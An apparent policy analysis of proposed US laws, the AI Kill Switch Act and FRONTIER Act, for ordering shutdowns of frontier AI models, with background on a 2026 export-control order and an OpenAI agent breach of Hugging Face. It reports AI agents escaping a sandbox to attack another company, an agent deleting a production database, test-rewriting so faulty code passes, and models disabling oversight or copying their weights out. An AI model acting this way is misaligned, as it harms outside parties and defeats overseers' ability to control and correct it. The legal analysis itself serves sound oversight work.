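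The Defense Production Act of 1950 does reach purely domestic business. The president can use it to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, to collect information about industry, and to make companies put defence orders first. President Biden used the information-collecting power for the reporting rule in his 2023 executive order. A president might try to use the allocation power to take chips away from a dangerous training run. But Congress wrote the act to get things produced, and the act has no procedure for finding a product dangerous and ordering its maker to stop. A court would probably be as sceptical of such an order as the Supreme Court was of Truman's steel seizure.

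The government therefore had no statute that let it directly order an American company to stop training a model or serving it to Americans, but it could credibly threaten to limit a model's distribution. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. In July, though, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at the government's request. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, described the action against Fable as the abrupt start of "a de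 facto licensing regime" under laws that Congress had not designed for frontier AI.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) established that the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not yet know whose it was. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It told the public the next day.

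The agents ran on two OpenAI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, and the other was unreleased. OpenAI was internally testing how well they could carry out complex cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from outside systems, but they escaped and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

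The test prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks, according to an OpenAI blog post quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Hacking attempts were therefore expected, but only inside the sandbox. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections around future training and evaluations. It also said it would keep reviewing the incident with Hugging Face and share its findings.

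The extent of the damage is unclear. Nextgov reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face's data pipelines, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described its systems as compromised, but neither gave a figure for the losses. Hugging Face raised the alarm, and OpenAI traced and contained the agents. No order from a federal agency was reported. A letter like the one to Anthropic would have been of little use, because an American company was testing its own models and the victim was also American.

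### What lawmakers took from the two events

The first complaints in Congress were about how the department had used its power. On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what tests supported the order, whether other companies' models had the same capability, whether he had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when the public got the model back. Kessler later confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and argued that it had not needed to.

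At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. His colleague Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

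After the breach, lawmakers talked more about the danger from the models themselves. Trahan called the breach "the latest preview of the catastrophic risk this technology can pose" without coherent federal standards. She and Obernolte had already released a bill, which Nextgov called the FRONTIER AI Act. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu cited both the breach and the administration's restrictions on new models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). He argued that the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

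## The AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026

Lieu and Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would make the largest AI companies keep the technical means to shut down their models, and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain incidents. It contains no licensing requirement, ban or pre-release test. The 15-page draft that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, so Lieu had a complete text before the breach became public.

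### Which models and companies

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices, as determined by the secretary. Because the test uses market prices, a company can't avoid it by owning its chips. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100 chip, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than the 10^26 in the Senate bills. If rental prices halved, the threshold would double to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The word "developed" may mean that experiments and failed runs count toward the $100 million, as well as the final training run.

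A separate test applies to the company. It must operate a covered model, or a system that incorporates one, and offer it to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had spent $300 million training a dangerous model but had not yet sold it would have no duties. A large software company that built its products on another firm's model could be covered, even if it could switch off only its own products and not the underlying model.

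A company that qualifies through an older model would seem to owe the shutdown duty for its new models too, because the duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". This reading works better than treating every model as a separate technology, because the revenue test covers the previous year. A model released in June would have earned nothing the year before, so its developer could escape the law for that model during its first months on the market.

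The same phrase matters for models that a company uses only internally. A developer that offers nothing to outsiders is plainly not covered. But if a developer already qualifies because of a model it sells, its unreleased models may also be covered, since the definition of covered technology doesn't require release. The sponsors presented the bill as a response to deployed models that go rogue, which suggests a narrower scope. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) also interprets the bill as limited to systems offered to third parties. Adding a sentence to the definitions that specifies whether unreleased models are covered would settle the question.

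Lieu said on CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" but did not rule out including them later in some kind of alert system. The bill's text mostly supports his reading, since a download is not obviously a hosted service or anything similar. But a cloud company that hosted someone else's open-weight model and earned enough from it could still be covered.

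The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect government networks and essential services. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology by regulation within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. In doing so, the secretary would have to consider factors including the burden on small businesses, the technology's capabilities, and how developers make its weights available. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would stay exempt.

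This is much more flexible than S. 5616 and S. 2938, under which Congress would have had to approve any change to the threshold. But the limits of an "update" are unclear. Changing $500 million to $300 million surely qualifies. If the department brought in purely internal developers by dropping the requirement that a company offer its technology to outsiders, a court might decide that it had rewritten the law.

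### The duty to keep a switch

Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news service, stressed that no government building would contain a button for turning off AI. Companies would build the controls and operate them. Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, meaning stop running the model to produce answers or actions;
- end users' access to it;
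- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as risking a covered incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the terms of service;
- shut the technology down.

A company that hosts its models can already do much of this, as Anthropic showed in June when it disabled two of them within hours. AI agents are harder to stop. If an agent has started programs on other people's computers, stopping inference prevents the model from making further decisions but leaves those programs running. If the model has copied its own weights to an outside machine, the developer may not be able to shut down the copy. The bill doesn't expressly require companies to practise a shutdown or prove that their controls work, although the department could add these requirements in its rules.

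The sponsors said that the act would establish a "graduated response framework", running from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The text is weaker than that. When it writes the rules, the department must *consider* requiring controls based on such a framework, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. The measures it must consider are:

- slowing the model's output, or limiting users' access or the computing power available to it;
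- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The department would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies. It could then leave the graduated measures out of the rules if it explained why. Even if it adopted them, officials could order a shutdown without first trying a slowdown, limited only by the separate requirement that an order be proportionate.

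A covered company would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That is slow for an emergency law, since the July attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. Reports on this schedule would be more useful for studying an incident than for stopping it. The department could learn of incidents earlier from victims or the press, and it could subpoena testimony and documents from the company.

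The bill exempts non-public information in companies' submissions from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. This answers Coyle's concern about S. 2938, but it would also make it harder for the public to find out how often models misbehave. The department must also publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, but these aren't due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rules.

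### Four kinds of incident

Only a "covered incident" can trigger the emergency power. The bill recognises four:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a covered technology down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a technology's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
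- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Act's examples of loss of control include a model disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting the system that monitors it, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The general definition is not limited to these examples and has no minimum level of harm.

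The bill's loose definition of loss of control makes the trigger for a halt very broad. In an op-ed about the bill, Lieu described an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a login credentials problem. Asked why, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." If that agent had run on a covered model, the secretary could probably have found a loss of control, even with damage far below $100 million. The same could be true of a coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes. S. 2938 has a similarly loose definition but uses it only for testing, not to trigger a halt.

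Leaving out a damage threshold is reasonable, because a model that hides its actions from its monitors is a warning sign, and officials who had to wait for ten deaths might act too late. But the bill could have required a serious risk of harm instead of actual harm, which would have excluded the coding agent.

The trigger is narrow in one respect, because all four kinds of incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and if the resulting behaviour counted as an incident, the companies that tested most thoroughly would face the most reports and orders. The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, but it doesn't define "other structured testing" or explain whether the exclusion continues after a model escapes from the test. For this reason, Broadband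 Breakfast and Anadolu Agency questioned whether the bill would have covered the July breach.

The bill also requires an incident to have happened before the secretary can act. If a company sold a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, the secretary could do nothing under the bill until the model's conduct led to a covered incident. The June order against Anthropic would probably have failed this test too, because it responded to a weakness that researchers had found, not a reported attack. In the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Ted Lieu's office nevertheless claimed that the bill "addresses the problems" behind both the breach and that order.

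### How an emergency order would work

To issue an order, the secretary, acting through CISA's director, must determine that a covered incident has occurred. The secretary must first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither has a veto. The bill doesn't set a standard of evidence for the finding or require a hearing beforehand.

The secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That action may include any of the controls the company must maintain, from suspending one user to shutting the model down. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary might also order a company to cut an agent off from the internet. The bill never mentions stopping a training run, and a court would probably want clearer language before allowing such an order.

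As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did); notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it may affect them; and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. Keeping the weights saves evidence and lets the company restart the model later. The secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress on the finding, the action ordered and the company involved. The report has no deadline.

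A company has 48 hours after a shutdown order to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. The secretary must decide within five days of the request. If the secretary does not respond by then, the request counts as refused. By contrast, the Romney group's bill would have left a company free to release its model if officials did not respond.

The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order. It has 60 days from the date of the order, or until 30 April in this example. It doesn't have to ask the secretary to reconsider first, and it may prefer not to, because the court usually won't hear a challenge while the same party's request for reconsideration is pending. The bill does not address whether the court can suspend the order during the case, but federal appeals courts generally have that power.

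This review process is a clear improvement on the export-control letter but weaker than the hearing nuclear licensees can demand. Under the Kill Switch Act, the official who issued the order would also decide whether it was a mistake, and the company would get its first independent hearing in court.

The bill sets no maximum length for an order, requires no periodic review and provides no procedure for lifting an order once the company has fixed the problem. A developer that needed three months to repair its model would by then have missed both deadlines and would depend on the secretary to withdraw the order. If the secretary refused or delayed for very long, general administrative law might let the developer sue, but that could take many more months. Even the Center for AI Policy's 2024 act, which was far more aggressive in most respects, would have ended a presidential emergency after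 a year unless Congress extended it. Orders limited to 30 days but renewable on new evidence would have let the secretary act just as quickly.

### Penalties

A company that violated the general requirements could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum is $20 million a day for violating the emergency section, including an order under it. At that rate, a company earning $500 million a year from its technology, the minimum under the revenue test, would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days, though a much larger company could hold out longer.

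The department would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty. It would also have to weigh the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability and past record, and whether the company had acted in good faith or reported itself. The secretary could refer a current or expected violation to the attorney general, who could ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief". In an emergency, a court order would probably be more useful than a fine. Unlike the Romney group's bill, the act includes no prison terms.

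Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This clause could excuse the failure that the bill is meant to prevent. If the secretary ordered a shutdown and the switch failed because of a software fault, the company could repair the fault three weeks later and argue that it had never broken the law, even though the model had kept running in the meantime. The clause makes sense for late reports and small record-keeping errors, but it should not apply to emergency orders.

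### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that no law requires a developer to be able to stop its own model. Lieu thinks this gap has become more dangerous as AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport systems. Moran said that AI should keep advancing and that "stewardship" meant making sure people could still control it.

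Lieu also wanted to replace improvised uses of older laws. His office complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, and his op-ed anticipated the objection that the government already has the tools it needs. An emergency statute with published triggers and a right to go to court would be better than another private letter. But the bill would not stop the Commerce Department from sending one, and the department would have good reason to do so if it feared a model that had not yet caused an incident.

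The announcement included statements from five advocacy groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, called it "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed to address the risk of human extinction. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, cited controlled tests in which advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those tests are good evidence of the danger, but they could not have triggered an order under the bill's exclusion.

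Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, predicted that developers who could monitor and stop their agents would win customers from those who could not. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the duty would cost too much, but it doesn't explain why companies would need a law to make them do something so profitable. One reason is that an escaped agent may harm outsiders like Hugging Face, whose losses don't appear in the developer's accounts.

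The sponsors also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they described it, the poll was about requiring companies to have that capability, so it is little evidence of whether voters want the secretary of homeland security to be able to order its use.

### Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. The article reported serious concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", though Thierer's own objections are more substantial. The draft's date shows that Lieu wrote it before the incident was known, although the breach probably helped him get attention for it.

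He thought it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. He accepted that companies might sometimes have to shut down their own systems, so he was objecting mainly to the federal order, and there he has a good case. Officials would have to learn of the attack, work out whose model was responsible, consult two other officials and make a finding, while a company that knew its model was attacking someone would normally stop it without being told. In July, OpenAI didn't identify its own agents until a week after the attack had ended. An order would be most useful when a company disputed the danger or didn't want to lose the revenue. It could also help during a longer incident, when officials would have time to act.

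Thierer also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies would do the minimum the rules required and stop competing to be safer. This can happen when regulators prescribe a particular method and the technology moves on. But the bill sets out what a company must be able to do and leaves the method to annual rules, which a company could exceed. Without a federal baseline, the least careful developer is free to take no precautions. The risk of a false baseline would be greater if companies or the public took a working switch as proof that a model was safe, since the bill requires no test of the model itself.

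His most serious concern was misuse. He called a government-mandated kill switch over an information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raised the First Amendment. Reason compared the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because it might threaten speech and create a single point of failure. H.R. 9917 is narrower because an order would go to one company after an incident and a court could review it. Lieu's call for a clear legal process partly answers the concern about misuse, since a published process makes abuse easier to challenge.

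The bill's text supports Thierer's objection more than he mentioned. Companies must be able to suspend users whom the secretary identifies as risking a violation of the law or of the company's terms of service. The secretary would have to find a covered incident before compelling a suspension, but the definition of loss of control is loose enough that this might not be hard. A political appointee could then try to use an order to remove particular people from a service they use to write and publish. A judge could strike down such an order under the proportionality requirement, but only after it had taken effect. Limiting suspensions to users connected with the incident would remove much of this danger.

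Thierer's remaining argument was that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. He pointed to commercial drones, where he blamed cautious regulation for America falling behind. The comparison is weak because drone companies needed approval before they could fly, and this bill would not make anyone wait before releasing a model. Lieu made the same point on CNBC, saying, "We don't slow down how they build their models." He compared the bill to car crash testing, but it requires no tests and is closer to a safety recall. The real commercial risk is an unjustified or endless shutdown, which again comes from the loose trigger and the lack of an expiry date.

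### Waiting in committee

Lieu introduced the bill with Moran as cosponsor, and the House referred it to the Homeland Security Committee. It was still there on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and no markup or floor vote had been reported by early December.

Lieu wanted the bill to pass before the end of the year and argued in the August CNBC interview that hacks by advanced models had made it urgent. By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, though both cases, like OpenAI's, arose during cybersecurity testing. On 9 November, after the elections, he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could still pass the bill in the lame duck session. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill-switch duty among the ideas under discussion but reported no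 clear consensus on what could pass.

If the bill lapses on 3 January 2027, Lieu will be in a better position to try again. On 18 November, House Democrats, who will control the chamber, elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. The same day, Crowell & Moring listed the Kill Switch Act among the measures it expected members to pursue in the next Congress and wrote that Lieu planned to push for it. He was also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set minimum national standards and let states go further.

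## Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, July 2026

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier model because of harm it might do, even if it had done none. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the same week, would let the government act only after an incident. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a much longer draft seven weeks earlier that gave no official the power to suspend a model.

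### The June draft

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It ran to nearly 300 pages and also covered AI education, the labour market and cybersecurity. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock called the draft's rules the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass the draft as written.

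Those rules relied on audits by independent verification organisations, private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have hired these assessors, who would have reported twice a year and could have referred violations to the attorney general. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, they would have had to make a referral, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted, and to do so within seven days.

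The attorney general could then have sought a fine of up to $1 million a day and a court order to comply with the audit rules. Those rules required a developer to hire an assessor, open its records and respond to reports, but did not clearly require it to fix a dangerous model. If a company had met these requirements but ignored the assessor's advice, a judge might have had nothing to order. Bullock made much the same criticism, and reported that Trahan's office was open to fixing the problem.

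The July bill requires these warnings to go to the commerce secretary instead, within 72 hours, and gives the secretary power to act on them. It also cuts the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and adds help with cyber weapons to the list of catastrophic risks. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed both texts, credited the changes to input from researchers, experts and civil society groups, according to Capitol Releases.

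The July bill drops some useful parts of the draft. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the July bill authorises no money and provides only for registration fees. The July bill also omits the draft's whistleblower protections, which Bullock had already found too weak because they covered employees who reported a breach of federal law but not those who reported a serious but legal danger. Company employees may be the first to know that a model is dangerous, so an emergency power would work better if they could safely report it.

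### Preemption in the two texts

The two texts also differ in how far they override state law. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock argued that courts would judge a law by its practical effect rather than its wording. If they did, the clause could have blocked a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state rules on children's chatbots that companies can meet only by changing how they train a model. He was willing to accept a narrower exchange, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replaced state rules on the same subjects.

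The July bill comes close to that exchange. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas where they concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill is aimed at. It is less certain than the summary suggests that the bill would override them, since a state could argue that the obligations in an existing law are not "new".

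The July bill's narrower preemption clause has no expiry date. The June draft's transparency, audit and preemption sections would all have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. Under the July bill, a state that found the federal rules outdated in 2032 would have to persuade Congress to change them.

The July bill would probably displace a state law that required developers to get their models approved because of catastrophic risk. Its effect on a state law that let a governor order a dangerous model offline is less clear, because such an order is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. The bill makes its emergency procedure exclusive only for federal officials, so the governor's power might survive unless a court found that it conflicted with the federal one.

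### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Its revenue and spending figures include affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
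| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register; publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

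According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, the yearly audit of a large developer checks whether the company followed its own plan, while the licensed assessor of a very large developer also judges whether the plan is good enough. A plan is good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The secretary can issue emergency orders to companies in all three tiers. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A start-up with no revenue that spent this much on a run could receive an order, although no licensed assessor would have examined its model. Covering such start-ups is sensible, because a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. But the secretary would know less about a start-up than about the largest companies, and might act too late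 or on weak evidence.

Officials could raise the three tiers' thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill requires them to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a company trained a dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations, the secretary would have no power over it until Congress amended the law.

The emergency power would also take effect well before the inspections meant to inform it. Nothing in the bill delays the power, so the secretary could use it on the day of enactment. The rules for licensing assessors would be due 180 days later, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. In the meantime, the secretary would have to rely on incident reports, the department's own testing and whatever companies chose to disclose.

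### Catastrophic and imminent risk

To suspend a model, the secretary must find that its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

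- helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A hundred unrelated thefts of $20 million each would not qualify either, though they total $2 billion, because no single incident would pass the threshold.

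The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic defended Fable by arguing that rival models could write the same exploit code. That argument would carry less weight under this definition, because rival models would not count as an alternative source. If they did, each developer could avoid being stopped by pointing to the others.

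*Imminent* is the vaguest part of the test. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is a chance of harm, which can be present today even if the harm is years away. Suppose a model can give a chemist weapons advice that nobody else offers, and the company estimates a one in a thousand chance each year that someone will use it to kill more than 50 people. Under a literal reading, that risk is already present, so it is imminent if the secretary considers one in a thousand "material", a word the bill does not define.

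A court would probably read *imminent* to require an urgent danger, because the bill calls these emergency orders and lets the secretary skip advance notice only if the risk is too imminent to allow it. Still, companies should not have to depend on a judge to supply that limit. The bill could require a substantial likelihood that serious harm will begin before ordinary procedures can prevent it.

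The test is more demanding in other respects. An agent that deleted a company's database could probably trigger the Kill Switch Act, but it would not justify an order under the FRONTIER Act unless the incident showed that something far larger might follow. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, pointed out that developers must report a model that escapes their control even if it causes no damage, but that the government can act only on large events. The government can act on the risk of such an event, however, so a small escape might be enough if it showed that the same model could attack a hospital network.

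### What an order can stop

The secretary could suspend or restrict any part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. An order might stop a training run, bar a company's researchers from using a model to build its successor, or prevent foreign customers from using it for cybersecurity work. It could also require the developer to maintain certain safeguards to keep the model running. These powers go much further than those in the Senate bills of 2024 and 2025, which could not have stopped training or internal use.

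The definitions leave some doubt about whether the bill covers a developer during its first frontier training run. The bill covers anyone who has started training a frontier model, but defines such a model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone makes available or uses in commerce. A developer whose run had used half that amount could argue that no frontier model existed yet. The argument would probably fail, because the bill's power over development would then rarely apply, but one more sentence in the definitions would rule it out.

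An order would normally cover later versions of the model that the developer had fine-tuned, merged with another model, or compressed by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them. It would also cover new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not use the suspended model to train a successor and release that successor under another name.

These rules bind only the developer, its affiliates, anyone who takes over their business, and others who know about the order and act together with them. A cloud company serving the model on the developer's behalf would have to stop. The rules would probably not bind a stranger who had downloaded published weights, or a competitor who had trained a model on the suspended model's answers without the developer's help. The secretary could not seize or destroy weights, so a suspended model would remain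 on the developer's computers, where someone could still steal it.

### Provisional and final orders

Every halt would begin with a provisional order. The secretary could issue one on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. A secretary who decided the danger left no time for this would have to explain why in writing and give the developer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

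An emergency order would have to identify the model, describe the dangerous conduct or circumstances, and state the restrictions. It would also have to specify what would end it and any corrective action that could remove the danger.

The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chose, would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The department would have to hand over all the information it had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill makes no exception for classified information, which could be a problem if the evidence came from intelligence agencies.

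To continue the halt, the secretary would have to issue a final order while the provisional one was still in force. The final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, it would also have to apply them and attach the results. But the bill does not require the department to publish methods, so a secretary could avoid the technical assessment by never publishing any.

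A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. The developer has no right to another hearing before a renewal.

Developers could ask the secretary at any time to lift an order, and the secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The secretary would have to lift all or part of the order once the developer met the stated conditions or the imminent risk had passed. A company that needed three months to repair its model would therefore have a clear process for returning it to the market, which the Kill Switch Act does not provide.

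### The calendar

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order without warning, the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day, and the department uses all the time it has.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four committees of Congress |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
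| 40 | The secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final order |
| 45 | The secretary issues a final order, and the developer sues the same day |
| 55 | The court must have set a schedule for the case |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the secretary has renewed it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses unless the secretary has renewed it again |

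If the secretary did not decide the hearing by day 45, the provisional order would expire, leaving no basis for a final order. The secretary could not serve the same order again, because a second provisional order needs materially different facts. The model would go back into use even if it was dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's suspensions, by contrast, stay in force while the dispute continues.

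A developer could shorten the halt by requesting a hearing early. A provisional order ends seven days after the hearing decision if that comes before day 45. If the developer requested a hearing on day 1 and the secretary decided on day 20, the order would end on day 27 unless a final order replaced it.

A developer that wanted to reach a judge quickly might skip the hearing. The secretary could then issue a final order as early as day 11, and the developer could sue at once. But the developer would give up its right to see the evidence and make the department defend it at a hearing, and the secretary could still wait until day 45 to issue the order.

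### The wait for a judge

While a provisional order is in force, no court may review or suspend it, except on constitutional grounds. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., the only court that can hear the case. The order stays in effect when the developer sues. The judge must move as quickly as possible and set a schedule within ten days, but has no deadline for a decision. The developer or the department can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment.

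A developer might therefore have to wait 45 days to file an ordinary legal challenge. If the judge then took two months to rule, the decision would come on about day 105, with 30 days left on the first final order. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June. Under this bill, a halt of that length could end before the company could ask a judge whether the secretary had enough evidence.

A provisional order might never get an ordinary review, because the bill lets a court consider the order's lawfulness only after a final order has been issued. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45, there would be no final order and so no case. A secretary with weak evidence could stop a product launch for six weeks and then drop the matter.

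Temporary relief would also be hard to get after a final order. Judges often suspend a government decision if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer serious harm while waiting. Under this bill, the court could suspend a final order only if it "determines" that the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. That wording seems to require more than a likely win, so a judge might need to work through most of the case first. The test also gives officials some room, since a judge would ask whether the secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, even if the judge would have decided differently.

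The constitutional exception preserves the courts' power to hear a claim that the emergency section, or "the structure or authority" of the secretary under the act, violates the Constitution. A company could argue immediately that Congress had no power to pass the law or had given the secretary too much authority. It is less clear whether the exception covers a company that accepts that the law is valid but argues that a particular order violates its right to free speech. A court might treat that as a claim that the section is unconstitutional as applied to the company, but the bill should make this explicit.

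Some delay is defensible. In the first few days, the department may not be able to assemble its evidence, and a judge who knew little about the model might release something dangerous. The Supreme Court has also accepted long waits after emergency action. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it upheld a law under which a suspended bank official might wait 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already indicted that official, so someone outside the regulator had found grounds for suspicion, whereas the secretary could act alone under the FRONTIER Act.

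Congress could keep the hearing but let a judge review the order sooner. For example, a court might check after ten days whether the secretary had some credible evidence, and leave the full challenge until after the hearing. That would prevent a baseless six-week halt without requiring a judge to settle difficult technical questions before the hearing.

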